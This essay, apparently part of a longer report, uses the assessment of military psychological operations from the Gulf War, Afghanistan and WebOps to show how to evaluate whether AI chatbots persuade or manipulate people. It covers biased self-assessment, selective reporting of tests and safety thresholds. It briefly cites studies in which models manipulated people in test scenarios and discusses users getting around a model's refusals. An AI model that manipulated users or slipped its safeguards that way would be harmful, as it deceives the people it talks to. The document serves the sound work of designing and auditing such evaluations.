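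This is good evidence that leaflets alone don't produce mass surrender. It is weaker evidence that they contribute little, because armies may drop more leaflets when the enemy is holding out. US forces also used leaflets in all three wars, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without any. Since the three conditions occurred together, nobody can tell from five periods which mattered most.

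A Colonel Dunbar told The Independent that psychological operations "do not win wars alone" but act as a "force multiplier". If that is literally true, no single share of surrenders can be credited to leaflets. Suppose that 2% of soldiers surrender with neither bombing nor leaflets, 3% with leaflets alone, 30% with bombing alone and 50% with both. Leaflets add 1 percentage point without bombing and 20 points with it, so their share of the 48-point rise depends on which comparison the assessor makes. A commander who is going to bomb anyway needs the 20-point figure. An AI evaluator should likewise state the conditions in which a message had its effect.

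The best evidence that the messages worked comes from single incidents. Goldstein and Jacobowitz, in their chapter on the Gulf War, include a sergeant's account of a bunker whose occupants had sat through a morning of bombardment. A three-man team dropped leaflets, with no result. The team then played a recorded appeal, which helicopter noise probably drowned out, and tried again from closer range. Men started to come out only when the team's linguist spoke live over the loudspeaker, and more than 400 eventually surrendered.

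The timing makes this more convincing than any leaflet count, since the bombardment had stopped producing results and the men moved soon after the live appeal. But the earlier bombing may have made them willing to listen. The account also comes from a member of the team, and teams have less reason to write up the bunkers where nobody came out.

### How the prisoner survey grew

The most quoted figures from 1991 come from a survey of about 250 Iraqi prisoners. Hosmer gives the results:

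| | Leaflets | Radio | Loudspeakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had been exposed to the messages | 98% | 58% | 34% |
| Believed them | 88% | 46% | 18% |
| Said they influenced their surrender or desertion | 70% | 34% | 16% |

Hosmer's footnotes lead back to a prisoner report dated 14 March 1991 and an April 1991 briefing by the 4th Psychological Operations Group, which had helped produce the leaflets and broadcasts. The US Army's VII Corps cited the prisoner report a year later in its account of the ground war. Hosmer warns that the sample must have been mostly front-line infantry, on whom the Coalition had concentrated its leaflets.

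Other writers dropped that caution. Goldstein and Jacobowitz, citing an interview with the commander of the same group, apply the 98% to the whole target audience of "300,000-plus Iraqi troops". A table in their chapter puts the number of Iraqis reached at 73,000, about a quarter of that audience. They present the 88% who believed the leaflets as the share of Iraqi forces whom the leaflets influenced as intended. They also treat the 46% who believed the radio as a measure of persuasiveness "relative to no transmissions", although the survey had no such comparison group. Psywarrior's *Gulf War Facts on the Effectiveness of PSYOP* describes the 98% as prisoners who saw or possessed leaflets and did what the leaflets urged.

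In its original form, the 98% measures exposure among prisoners. The 70% comes closest to a claim about cause, but it is the prisoners' own judgement, given to the army holding them. For a random sample of 250 people, the margin of error on 70% would be only about six points. The larger problem is that the interviewers spoke only to men who had surrendered.

### Why prisoners alone can't answer the question

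GulfLINK (1996), a US government collection of Gulf War records, includes declassified comments from American units that show how easy the mistake is to make. One unit called the campaign "very successful" because every prisoner had a leaflet. Another gave a better answer, writing that it could not make an evaluation.

To learn anything from the 98%, an assessor also needs to know what share of the soldiers who did not surrender had seen a leaflet. Nobody seems to have measured this. Suppose it was 95%. The likelihood ratio is the share of surrendering soldiers who had seen a leaflet divided by the share of the other soldiers who had, which here is 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two shares were equal, so with a ratio this close to 1, knowing that a soldier had seen a leaflet would barely help predict whether he surrendered.

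Applied to an invented army of 100,000 men, of whom 35,000 surrender, the two percentages give these numbers:

| | Surrendered | Did not surrender | Share who surrendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a leaflet | 34,300 | 61,750 | 35.7% |
| Did not see one | 700 | 3,250 | 17.7% |
| Everyone | 35,000 | 65,000 | 35.0% |

In this example, men who saw a leaflet surrendered twice as often as men who didn't. Nearly everyone saw one, so learning that a man did raises the estimated chance that he surrendered only from 35.0% to 35.7%. That small increase doesn't show that the leaflets had no effect. But the comparison between the two groups depends on the few men who didn't see a leaflet, who were probably unusual, such as men posted far from the front.

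The result also depends heavily on the missing figure, which nobody collected. If 98% of the men who held out had seen a leaflet, the surrender rate would be 35% whether or not men had seen one. If 99% had, men who saw a leaflet would have surrendered less often (34.8%) than men who didn't (51.9%). A change of four percentage points is enough to make the leaflet look counterproductive instead of powerful. In the actual survey, the 2% who had not seen a leaflet were about five people.

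Even the full table wouldn't show what caused the surrenders. Soldiers use safe-conduct passes to surrender, so a soldier who has already decided to give up has good reason to look for a pass. A company would run into the same problems if it interviewed only users who had changed their minds about a candidate and found that nearly all of them had asked its chatbot about the election.

### Afghanistan, 2001–2010

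In Afghanistan, the dispute was usually over whether the messages had failed. In *Can't Count It, Can't Change It*, Rate (2011), an Air Force officer, quotes a claim that American efforts had "proven to be an effective measure" against terrorism, and asks where the evidence is, given that Afghans' attitudes towards the United States were getting worse. In 2009 the House Appropriations Committee also questioned whether the Department of Defense could evaluate the impact of its influence programmes in general. The department reduced its request from nearly $1 billion to $626 million, and Congress then took off another $100 million.

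*U.S. Military Information Operations in Afghanistan* (Munoz, 2012) is the fullest public assessment and covers a decade of operations. RAND's press release on the study, *U.S. Military's Efforts to Influence Afghan Population Have Grown Less Effective Over Time* (2012), describes results ranging from "very successful" to counterproductive. Overall, the efforts became less successful as Afghans grew disenchanted with foreign occupation. Munoz thought the most notable shortcoming was the failure to counter Taliban propaganda sufficiently.

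That disenchantment is also the main rival explanation for the decline. The messages may have got worse, or they may have been just as good but less effective because the war was going badly. Attitudes might have fallen even faster if the broadcasts had stopped. Munoz also found a gap between doctrine and what units did in the field, so poor execution is another possibility. The ten-year decline is consistent with all of these explanations. Three years later, Munoz and Dick (2015), in *Information Operations*, were still urging the Department of Defense to establish measures of effectiveness.

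### What the Army's manual says about cause

The Department of the Army accepts in its 2024 manual on audience analysis that only some evaluations show a clear cause and effect, and that most depend on judgement. Separating the results of planned operations from those of spontaneous events gets harder as more things affect the audience.

Later, however, the manual uses a much easier test, under which an influence effort counts as having met its objective once a behaviour or attitude reaches its threshold. A commander who wants more farmers to report shells will be glad of an increase whatever caused it. But if a fatal accident caused it, the commander would be wrong to treat the increase as a reason to order more posters.

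An accurate forecast doesn't show that the message caused the change, even if analysts state how uncertain the forecast is, as the Department wants them to. An analyst who expected leaflets to persuade Iraqi soldiers to surrender would have been right about the surrenders even if bombing and hunger had caused them all.

Forecasts would be more useful in pairs. Before a campaign, an analyst could write down how many farmers will report shells with the posters and how many without, say 150 and 100. If 150 reports come in, the estimated effect is 50 reports. That estimate is only as accurate as the forecast of 100, which nobody can check in a district that has the posters. But the analyst can make the same kind of forecast for districts without posters and see how often it is right.

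Comparing the result with a baseline has the same weakness, because past behaviour doesn't show what people would have done next without the message. Other events may intervene, as they did in Afghanistan, or the behaviour may already be changing, as Iraqi desertion was before the first leaflet fell.

A baseline can also mislead when underlying conditions haven't changed. Suppose a district averages five deaths from unexploded shells every six months, and soldiers start a campaign there because eight people died in the last six. The expected number for the next six months is still five, so deaths will fall by 38% on average even if the campaign does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is likely to affect any campaign started in response to an unusually bad period. A baseline covering several years reduces this problem and shows existing trends, but it doesn't account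 for new events.

### Designs that can separate the causes

Random assignment is the best solution here too. In the field, assessors usually have to assign whole districts at random, because a radio broadcast can't reach one farmer and miss the neighbours.

Randomized tests often include too few districts or units to show whether the message caused the change. In 1991 the Coalition chose six Iraqi infantry divisions for leaflet warnings coordinated with heavy bombing. If it had bombed all six but drawn lots to decide which three to warn, there would have been 20 possible draws. Even if the three warned divisions had lost the most men to desertion, a result that extreme in either direction would occur by chance in 2 of the 20 draws, or 10% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With eight divisions and four warned, the figure would be 2 in 70, or about 3%.

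No commander should withhold a warning that could save lives to get a better estimate. An assessor can often avoid withholding a message by staggering its delivery, so that everyone eventually gets it. If a force can cover only a few districts a month, some have to wait anyway, so it can choose the order at random and compare the districts that have started with those still waiting. The comparison ends when the last district starts, so long-term effects remain uncertain.

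When assessors can't choose districts by lot, they can pair each district that received the message with a similar one that did not. But commanders choose districts for a reason, and that reason may itself affect the outcome. If they broadcast where security is worst, even a good campaign will look bad when its districts are compared with quieter ones.

Difference in differences deals with part of this problem by comparing changes instead of levels. In an invented example, a force broadcasts messages in some districts to build trust in the local police, while the war is going badly in all districts.

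| Share of people who trust the police | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts with broadcasts | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Districts without broadcasts | 58% | 35% | −23 points |
| Difference | 2 points | 10 points | 8 points |

The estimated effect of the broadcasts on trust is 8 points. An assessor who only compared trust with the baseline would conclude that the broadcasts had failed, since trust fell by 15 points. Comparing only the final levels would credit the broadcasts with 10 points, but 2 of those were there from the start. So the decline in Afghanistan can't show by itself that the messages did harm or were useless.

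The calculation assumes that trust would have fallen equally in both sets of districts without the broadcasts. Assessors can check whether trust moved in parallel in earlier years, but not whether it would have continued to do so. The estimate also fails if the districts with broadcasts got extra patrols at the same time. If the radio signal reaches the comparison districts, the effect will usually look smaller than it is.

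Another method is to give people a way to respond that they could learn about only from the message, such as a telephone number that appears on one poster and nowhere else. Calls to that number show that people used the poster, but not that they would otherwise have stayed silent. Suppose the new number receives 40 calls in a month while calls to the old number fall from 100 to 70. If nothing else changed, 30 of the 40 callers would have called anyway, and the poster produced only 10 extra reports. Assessors should therefore count all reports and, if possible, choose at random which districts get the poster.

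The Coalition tried something similar in 1991, when its broadcasts gave particular Iraqi commanders a radio frequency on which they could offer to surrender. Hosmer reports only a few "nibbles". US Special Operations Command later wrote that no surrenders were documented, and that the true aim was to make Iraqi officers distrust their own communications. That may well have been the aim from the start, but counting replies could not show whether the broadcasts achieved it.

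### What AI companies could test

AI companies are much better placed than armies to test whether a message caused a change. They can give a new version of a model to randomly chosen users and withhold it from others for a few weeks. They can also stagger a release by country, although countries are few and differ from one another. Their logs record which users raised a subject and the model's replies, whereas an army rarely knows who has read a leaflet.

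A company shouldn't secretly assign users to a model that pushes a political view. It can randomise a safeguard, such as an instruction to give the case for each main party when somebody asks how to vote. Half the users get the safeguard first and the rest a month later. If users from both groups agree to a survey, the difference in their answers shows what the safeguard changes. The company should compare everyone it assigned to each group, because the safeguard may affect who keeps using the chatbot. Researchers can recruit volunteers to measure stronger persuasion, as Kalla did for the eight-week experiment.

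Logs stop at the edge of the product, however. A user in the withheld group may ask a competitor's chatbot the same question. If a propagandist uses a model to write posts and publishes them elsewhere, the developer has a record of the writing and the social media platform has a record of the readers. They would have to combine their data even to establish who saw the posts. How much a company can find out therefore depends on the harm:

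| Possible harm | What could be compared or traced | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot steers people to sponsored products | Purchases by random groups with and without the sponsored suggestions | Purchases made elsewhere |
| A chatbot talks someone into sending money to a fraudster | Payments to an account named only in the conversation | Victims who never report it |
| A chatbot spreads false health beliefs | Survey answers from random groups with and without a safeguard | Illness years later |
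| A propagandist publishes posts written with a model | Opinions in areas where the platform removed the posts earlier or later, in random order | Effects of copies on other platforms |
| Chatbots change an election result | Stated votes in random groups of users | Actual votes, and effects on people who never used the chatbot |

Fraud is the easiest of these to attribute in a single case, because the victim would very likely not have sent money to that account without the conversation. They might still have fallen for another fraud.

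### Why election influence is so hard to attribute

Votes are secret, so a company can only ask people how they voted. Users also talk to friends and relatives, which spreads any effect into the comparison group. And each election happens only once, so the company can't observe how the same country would have voted without the chatbot.

Comparing areas within a country is of limited help. Suppose the change in a party's vote share between elections has a standard deviation of 4 points across areas, and chatbots shift the share by half a point in the areas where people use them. By the formula from the section on experiments, a researcher would need 16 × (4/0.5)², or 1,024, areas in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. The United Kingdom has only 650 constituencies. Good data on earlier elections and polls would reduce the number needed, but campaigns concentrate on close contests,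 so the areas they target already differ from the rest.

Half a percentage point can decide a close election, so a message could change the outcome even if its effect is too small for anyone to identify from the results. An evaluator can instead multiply a laboratory effect by an estimate of exposure, as in the invented text campaign. That is a reasonable way to judge the risk, but the evaluator should describe the answer as a calculation, not an observed effect.

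Some harms are rare, as when a model persuades one official to approve something dangerous. No comparison group can show what that official would have done without the model. Investigators have to reconstruct the decision from the logs and what the official knew at each point, much as the sergeant's account does for the bunker.

### An unmeasured effect may still exist

Defenders of psychological operations often reply that a lack of proof doesn't mean a lack of effect, and they are right. In the Gulf War, the scale of Iraqi desertion became clear only after the fighting ended, so anyone who had judged Iraqi morale by the number of men crossing into Saudi Arabia would have missed most of the collapse. For the same reason, an AI company can't take much comfort from the fact that nobody has shown that a chatbot swung an election.

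Finding no effect is stronger evidence when the study could have detected a small one. Suppose two studies of a chatbot both find no statistically significant change in voting. The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 0.6 percentage points in the first study and from −6 to 8 in the second. The first is good evidence that any effect is smaller than one point. The second is compatible with a shift of several points in either direction, so a developer who cited it as evidence of safety would be misleading people.

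The defenders' reply doesn't show that the unmeasured effect is a good one. Some operations in Afghanistan were counterproductive, and such damage can go unmeasured as easily as success. People who believe in a hidden effect should say what traces it would leave and where nobody has looked. For instance, if leaflets drove Iraqi desertion, divisions that received more leaflets should have had more desertions than equally bombed and equally hungry divisions that received fewer. Hosmer had testimony from 25 of the roughly 43 Iraqi divisions, so an analyst with records of the leaflet drops could at least have tried to make this comparison.

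## Judging and reporting the result

A well-designed comparison is of limited use if the people running it need a particular answer. In US military influence programmes, the assessors have often worked for the unit or company that made the messages, and outside reviewers have repeatedly criticised the results. AI developers are in a similar position when they test their own models before release.

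### What outside reviewers found

In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's military information support operations. The GAO did not publish the review, but USA Today obtained a copy. *Report raps military propaganda efforts as ineffective* (Vanden Brook, 2013) describes three weaknesses the auditors found. Neither the Pentagon nor Congress had a complete picture of the programmes and their funding. The Pentagon couldn't measure effects well enough to decide where the money should go. And because it lacked goals, it couldn't be reasonably sure it was spending money in the countries that needed it.

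The headline makes a stronger claim than the auditors did. They accepted that some teams had succeeded in the 22 countries where the programmes ran, but concluded that it was "unclear whether MISO activities are effective overall". Unclear evidence of effectiveness does not show that the programmes were ineffective. The Pentagon partly agreed with the criticism and said it had a pilot programme to assess effectiveness.

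US Special Operations Command had already looked for outside help in 2012, when it asked companies how they would "prove measures of effectiveness" for propaganda programmes. Locker (2014) reported that it never awarded the contract because of budget issues. By January 2014 it was about to seek an independent contractor again, according to Roll Call's *Do Military Propaganda Efforts Work?* (2014). A contractor could have read "prove" in the 2012 request as an instruction either to check the measures or to show that the programmes worked.

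In Afghanistan, the Army hired one company, Leonie Industries, both to produce messages and to assess them. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Contract and Controls Over Information Operations Assessments in Afghanistan Should Be Strengthened* (2013) criticises the contract for not separating the two jobs and for setting no measurable standards for the work. The official supervising the company checked a monthly invoice listing the messages it had produced, but had no agreed method for judging their quality. The task force's commander replied that the company was not assessing its own work, but agreed to tighten the written procedures. The report raised the appearance of a conflict of interest, but its published pages don't show that anyone biased a result.

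The same auditors found that an early unit had started to write down how the task force produced and assessed its messages, but went home before finishing, and no later unit had finished it. If each new team assesses messages in its own way, nobody can tell whether a change in results from one year to the next comes from the audience or from the assessors.

GAO found in 2019 that the Pentagon had made limited progress on its 2016 strategy for information operations. The Intercept's *New Report Reveals Dirty Secret of Army Psychological Operations* (2024) reports that an inspector general found the Army's psychological operations groups had only 60% of their authorised strength. Such units probably have few people to spare for assessment.

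The most favourable review is the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Africa Command Military Information Support Operations* (2025). It examined three of the command's message series and concluded that the command had measured their effectiveness as official guidance requires. But the inspectors were checking whether the command followed the guidance, which it could do even if its measurements showed that the messages had no effect. They also note that the Pentagon directs future funding towards "effective activities", which gives every command a reason to describe its activities as effective. The inspector general's office blacked out the main problem the inspectors found before releasing the report in 2026.

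### WebOps

In January 2017 the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation of WebOps, a US Central Command programme that contacted people on social media to dissuade them from supporting the Islamic State. AP drew on internal documents and more than a dozen interviews, and found incompetence, cronyism and skewed data (CBS News, *U.S. bid to counter ISIS online recruiting, WebOps, inept, AP finds*). C4ISRNET's *US misfires fighting ISIS online, Part III* covers the findings on measurement.

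Colsa, the contractor, scored its own employees' online conversations by judging whether the other person's comments showed militant or more tolerant views. Three former scorers told AP that a manager encouraged them to report progress even if there was none. One of them said the manager wanted some progress but not too much, because the scores also had to show enough militancy to justify further funding. Former workers also said the company inflated its count of "engagements" with a program that sent the same tweet repeatedly to each of a target's followers, so 5,000 engagements in a day were often a single tweet.

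These witnesses were anonymous, and people who leave a job unhappily may exaggerate. The manager declined to comment. Colonel Victor Garcia, who had run the division responsible, said the data received enough scrutiny and the programme was succeeding. But some of the evidence comes from a 2014 written review by more than 40 Defense Department data specialists. They found that two analysts had only a 69% chance of giving the same conversation the same score, and one of the specialists told AP that useful conclusions require at least 90%.

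A simple model shows why 69% agreement is too low. Suppose there are two labels, militant and tolerant, and each scorer independently labels any comment correctly with probability a. Two scorers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so a² + (1 − a)² = 0.69, which gives a = 0.81. If only 5% of comments are truly militant, the scorers will label 0.81 × 5% + 0.19 × 95%, or about 22%, as militant. With 90% agreement, they would label about 10% as militant. Even an honest team could therefore have reported an alarming level of militancy that was mostly scoring error.

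Errors of this kind do less damage when a researcher only compares averages. When Dementaviciute and colleagues had a second model judge rescore three of their tests, it agreed only moderately with the first on individual attempts (Cohen's kappa between 0.63 and 0.69). But the two judges ranked the models almost identically on two of the tests, with a correlation of at least 0.97, and less similarly on the third, with a correlation of 0.73. Averaging can't remove errors that all lean the same way, like those the WebOps manager reportedly asked for.

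The 2014 reviewers recommended outside oversight. One of them told AP that WebOps staff resisted it, saying assessment would distract them from the enemy, and that Central Command accepted this. Garcia disputed the account. AP's reports also alleged conflicts of interest in a new contract worth up to $500 million. Military Times (2017) reported that a House committee opened an investigation after AP's reports.

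### How practitioners end up with bad measures

Soldiers can also produce misleading figures without anyone telling them to. *Falling Short in Measures of Effectiveness* (Holzmann and O'Connell, 2016) gives the example of a team that hands out 500 handbills in each of two cities every Wednesday for a month, asking people to report crimes by telephone. Such a team often reports 4,000 handbills as its measure of effectiveness, although it doesn't know whether anybody understood the handbill or made a call. Rate describes the same mistake with website visits, and says practitioners make it because they are "desperate" to show some success.

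Holzmann and O'Connell write that units often choose a good measure of effectiveness but have no way of collecting the data for it. This is easy to miss because the plan does list a measure. An AI developer would make the same mistake by promising to monitor a released model for manipulation without deciding who will read the conversations or what they will look for.

Holzmann and O'Connell also complain that finished reports end up in a folder on a local drive, where nobody opens them again. They want units to publish failures as well as successes so that others can avoid repeating expensive mistakes.

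Units have a reason not to report failures. In interviews for their 2015 desk reference, Paul and colleagues found that some people in Congress doubted the value of influence programmes and would consider cutting them substantially. Steve Tatham, a retired British naval officer with long experience in the field, told them that practitioners needed to admit that particular activities had failed without implying that the whole field had. This is hard when every admission could lead to cuts. But congressional staff also said that the reports they received still described what programmes produced rather than what they achieved. By hiding failures, units may therefore make Congress more suspicious and cuts more likely.

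Masick proposes a separate assessment unit, and Holzmann and O'Connell suggest something similar. Such a unit would help with continuity, and its members would not be judging their own operations or defending their own plans. But Masick wants to staff it with experienced operators who have a "vested interest" in the success of such operations. They would know what to look for, though they might be reluctant to conclude that a whole type of operation doesn't work. Outside contractors have a different weakness, since they may hope for another contract.

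No assessor is completely independent, so readers should ask who paid, who chose the test, who saw the raw data and who could stop publication. Paul and colleagues list justifying a decision already made among the poor reasons for doing an assessment. If a company announced a release date before its persuasion test began, readers should also ask what result would have changed the date.

### RAND's checklist and five levels

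RAND also published a shorter handbook for practitioners, which comes with a checklist for "metaevaluation", the evaluation of an evaluation. Paul and colleagues designed the checklist for efforts that aim to influence people, not for work that only supports such efforts. The handbook sets out seven good practices for military staff, but a reviewer can turn each one into a question about an AI test.

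| Practice in the handbook | What to ask about an AI test |
|---|---|
| Set clear, realistic and measurable goals | What was the developer trying to find out? |
| Start assessment during planning | Did the developer choose the outcome and threshold before seeing any results? |
| Connect activities to objectives | Which links between the test and the feared harm have evidence behind them? |
| Establish a baseline | What would people have believed or done without the model? |
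| Keep measures consistent over time | Did the previous model face the same questions, judge and instructions? |
| Treat assessment as iterative | What did the developer change after the last test? |
| Provide resources | Was the sample large enough to detect an effect that would matter? |

In the desk reference, Paul and colleagues also arrange evaluation into five levels, from bottom to top: the need for the effort, its design and theory, its implementation, its outcome and its cost-effectiveness. Each level depends on those below it, so an assessor who finds a disappointing outcome should look for the cause in the levels below. If a leaflet campaign produces no surrenders, the leaflets may have landed in the wrong valley (implementation), or the soldiers may never have been free to leave (theory).

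A model may score low on an AI persuasion test because it refused or because a length limit cut off its arguments. In either case, the score is weak evidence of how persuasive the model could be. A commander whose psychological operation scores low is disappointed and wants to know why, but a developer may be relieved by a low score and not investigate. A reviewer of an AI test should therefore examine low scores at least as carefully as high ones.

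### Who benefits from which result

Military units nearly always gain by showing an effect. An AI developer may gain by showing that its model poses little risk, which makes the model easier to release, or that it is impressive, because customers will pay for a model that sells products or raises money. The same company can do both, describing the model to customers as a gifted communicator and to regulators as a modest persuader. Outsiders also have interests. Academics can publish a striking result more easily, and an alarming one helps a safety organisation raise funds.

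People can get the result they prefer without falsifying anything, because each choice in the table is defensible and moves the result in a fairly predictable direction.

| Choice | Makes the model look less persuasive | Makes it look more persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Released model, with refusals scored as zero | Model before its final safety training |
| Instructions | A single instruction | The best of several |
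| Comparison | Another persuasive message | A neutral conversation |
| Participants | People with firm views | People with weak views |
| Outcome | A costly action weeks later | An opinion straight after the conversation |

A reader can check whether a developer's choices all push the result the same way. If they do, the developer should at least report a second version of the analysis with some of those choices reversed.

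The choice of test gives developers even more room to shape the result. Among the five frontier models that Dementaviciute and colleagues examined, the rankings from eight automated tests had an average correlation of about zero. If the rankings were completely unrelated, any one of those models would have an 83% chance of coming last on at least one test, and a 68% chance of coming last on one and first on another. A developer who ran all eight tests and published one could therefore usually choose between a reassuring last place and an impressive first place. The simplest protection is to name the tests beforehand and publish every result.

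### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Many developers publish safety frameworks that set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) and the EU's code of practice both cover manipulation, according to Dementaviciute and colleagues.

A commitment to assess a risk, such as the one in the EU's code, is weaker than a commitment to act on a particular result. A company could test every model for persuasion and still release all of them. To judge a framework, a reader needs to know whether a persuasion result can delay a release, what that result would be, and who decides. A company may also address persuasion through its rules for users instead of measuring it as a capability. Those rules might stop a political campaign that obeys them, but they provide no evidence of what the model could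 do for someone who ignores them. Because companies revise their frameworks, an evaluator should cite the version in force at the time of the test.

### What a threshold means when tests disagree

A threshold for "persuasion" in general would require models to have a general persuasive ability that can be measured, and the evidence for one is weak. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a study that tested six models in six situations where they could manipulate. The models that manipulated most in one situation did not reliably manipulate most in another (average correlation 0.055). They also cite a comparison of 56 benchmarks in which safety tests meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly.

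Developers can avoid part of this problem by setting a separate threshold for each harm. The fraud threshold could be a certain share of volunteers handing over money in a realistic simulation, and the election threshold could be a certain change in stated voting intention. Where possible, thresholds should refer to effects on people, because an automated ranking only shows which of fifteen models did best. Even the best may be harmless, or all fifteen may be dangerous.

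Using several thresholds forces a trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers. If a developer runs eight independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and holds back the model when any test raises an alarm, a harmless model has a 34% chance of being held back (1 − 0.95⁸). Holding it back only if all eight raise an alarm would nearly eliminate false alarms, but a model that was dangerous in only one way would almost always pass.

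The developer can keep the overall false alarm rate near 5% by limiting each test's chance of a false alarm to 0.6%. A test that had an 80% chance of detecting a given effect then has a 53% chance, and getting back to 80% takes about 63% more participants. Running fewer tests, chosen to match the harms that matter most, would require fewer extra participants.

Dementaviciute and colleagues warn that a single result may give "a false sense of safety". They advise regulators to ask which tasks the developer used, what it told the model to do and how it scored refusals. Regulators could also ask for the results of any tests the developer ran but did not report.

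### False alarms and false reassurance

After a false alarm, a developer delays or restricts a model that would have done little harm. This hurts the company and also its users, because persuasion is useful in education and health communication. Congress would make the same kind of mistake if it cut a military programme that was working but whose effects nobody could prove. After false reassurance, a developer releases a model that manipulates people effectively, and the mistake may go unnoticed because harms such as election influence are hard to attribute. A developer can correct a false alarm with another test, but it can't take back a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

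The harm each kind of error would do determines how sure a developer should be before restricting a model. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, F the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from missing a dangerous model. Restricting the model is the better choice when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F / (F + M). If missing a dangerous model is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should restrict the model once p exceeds 10%. If the two errors are equally harmful, it should wait until p exceeds 50%.

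The formula doesn't determine how harmful each kind of error is, and people will disagree about that. Much of the harm from a false alarm falls on the developer, while most of the harm from false reassurance falls on the public, so a developer left to itself will tend to demand too much evidence before it acts. This is a good argument for letting someone else set the ratio between the two harms. But regulators may restrict too much, because the public will blame them for a scandal but rarely for a useful product that never appeared. Whoever chooses the ratio should publish it before the test.

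### A completed reporting form

Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot called Model K. Before testing it, the developer decides to add safeguards if there is more than a 10% chance that the model can raise the share of people who sign a petition by 15 percentage points or more. It sets the bar at 10% because it considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm.

In the experiment, 310 of 1,000 people sign after Model K tries to persuade them, compared with 200 of 1,000 after a neutral conversation. The effect is 11 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.31 × 0.69/1,000 + 0.20 × 0.80/1,000), or 1.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from 7.2 to 14.8. With no other evidence, the chance that the true effect is at least 15 points is about 2%.

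Model K did not argue as asked in 12% of the persuasive conversations. If those conversations had no effect, and the people in them would otherwise have responded like everyone else, the model's effect when it does argue is 11/0.88, or 12.5 points, with an interval from 8.2 to 16.8. The chance that this effect is at least 15 points is about 13%. The released model passes under the developer's rule, but the same model without its refusals would not. The developer should find out how easily users can get around the refusals before relying on them.

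| Item | Entry for Model K |
|---|---|
| Claim | As released, Model K raises petition signing by less than 15 percentage points. The developer set this threshold before the test. |
| Audience | 2,000 UK adults from a paid online panel, assigned at random to two equal groups. The panel has no children and few people who rarely go online. |
| Behaviour stage | Behaviour: signing a real petition at the end of the conversation. |
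| Comparison | A neutral conversation of similar length with the same model. |
| Effect with interval | 31% signed, compared with 20% in the neutral group: 11 points (95% interval 7.2 to 14.8). |
| Refusal rate | 12%: the model refused outright in 8% of conversations and gave both sides in another 4%. Effect when it argued as asked: about 12.5 points (8.2 to 16.8). |
| Exposure assumption | If 2% of adults had such a conversation and responded like the participants, there would be about 2,200 extra signatures per million adults. The 2% is a guess based on reply rates to campaign texts. |
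| Independent check | A university team reproduced the figures from the raw data. It also relabelled 200 conversations and agreed with the developer on 94% of them about whether the model had argued as asked (kappa 0.72). The developer paid for the check and chose the petitions, but could not block publication. |
| What the result does not show | Whether signers changed their beliefs, or whether any change lasted. Whether Model K could get people to vote differently or send money. What it could do over many conversations, or after someone removed its refusals. |
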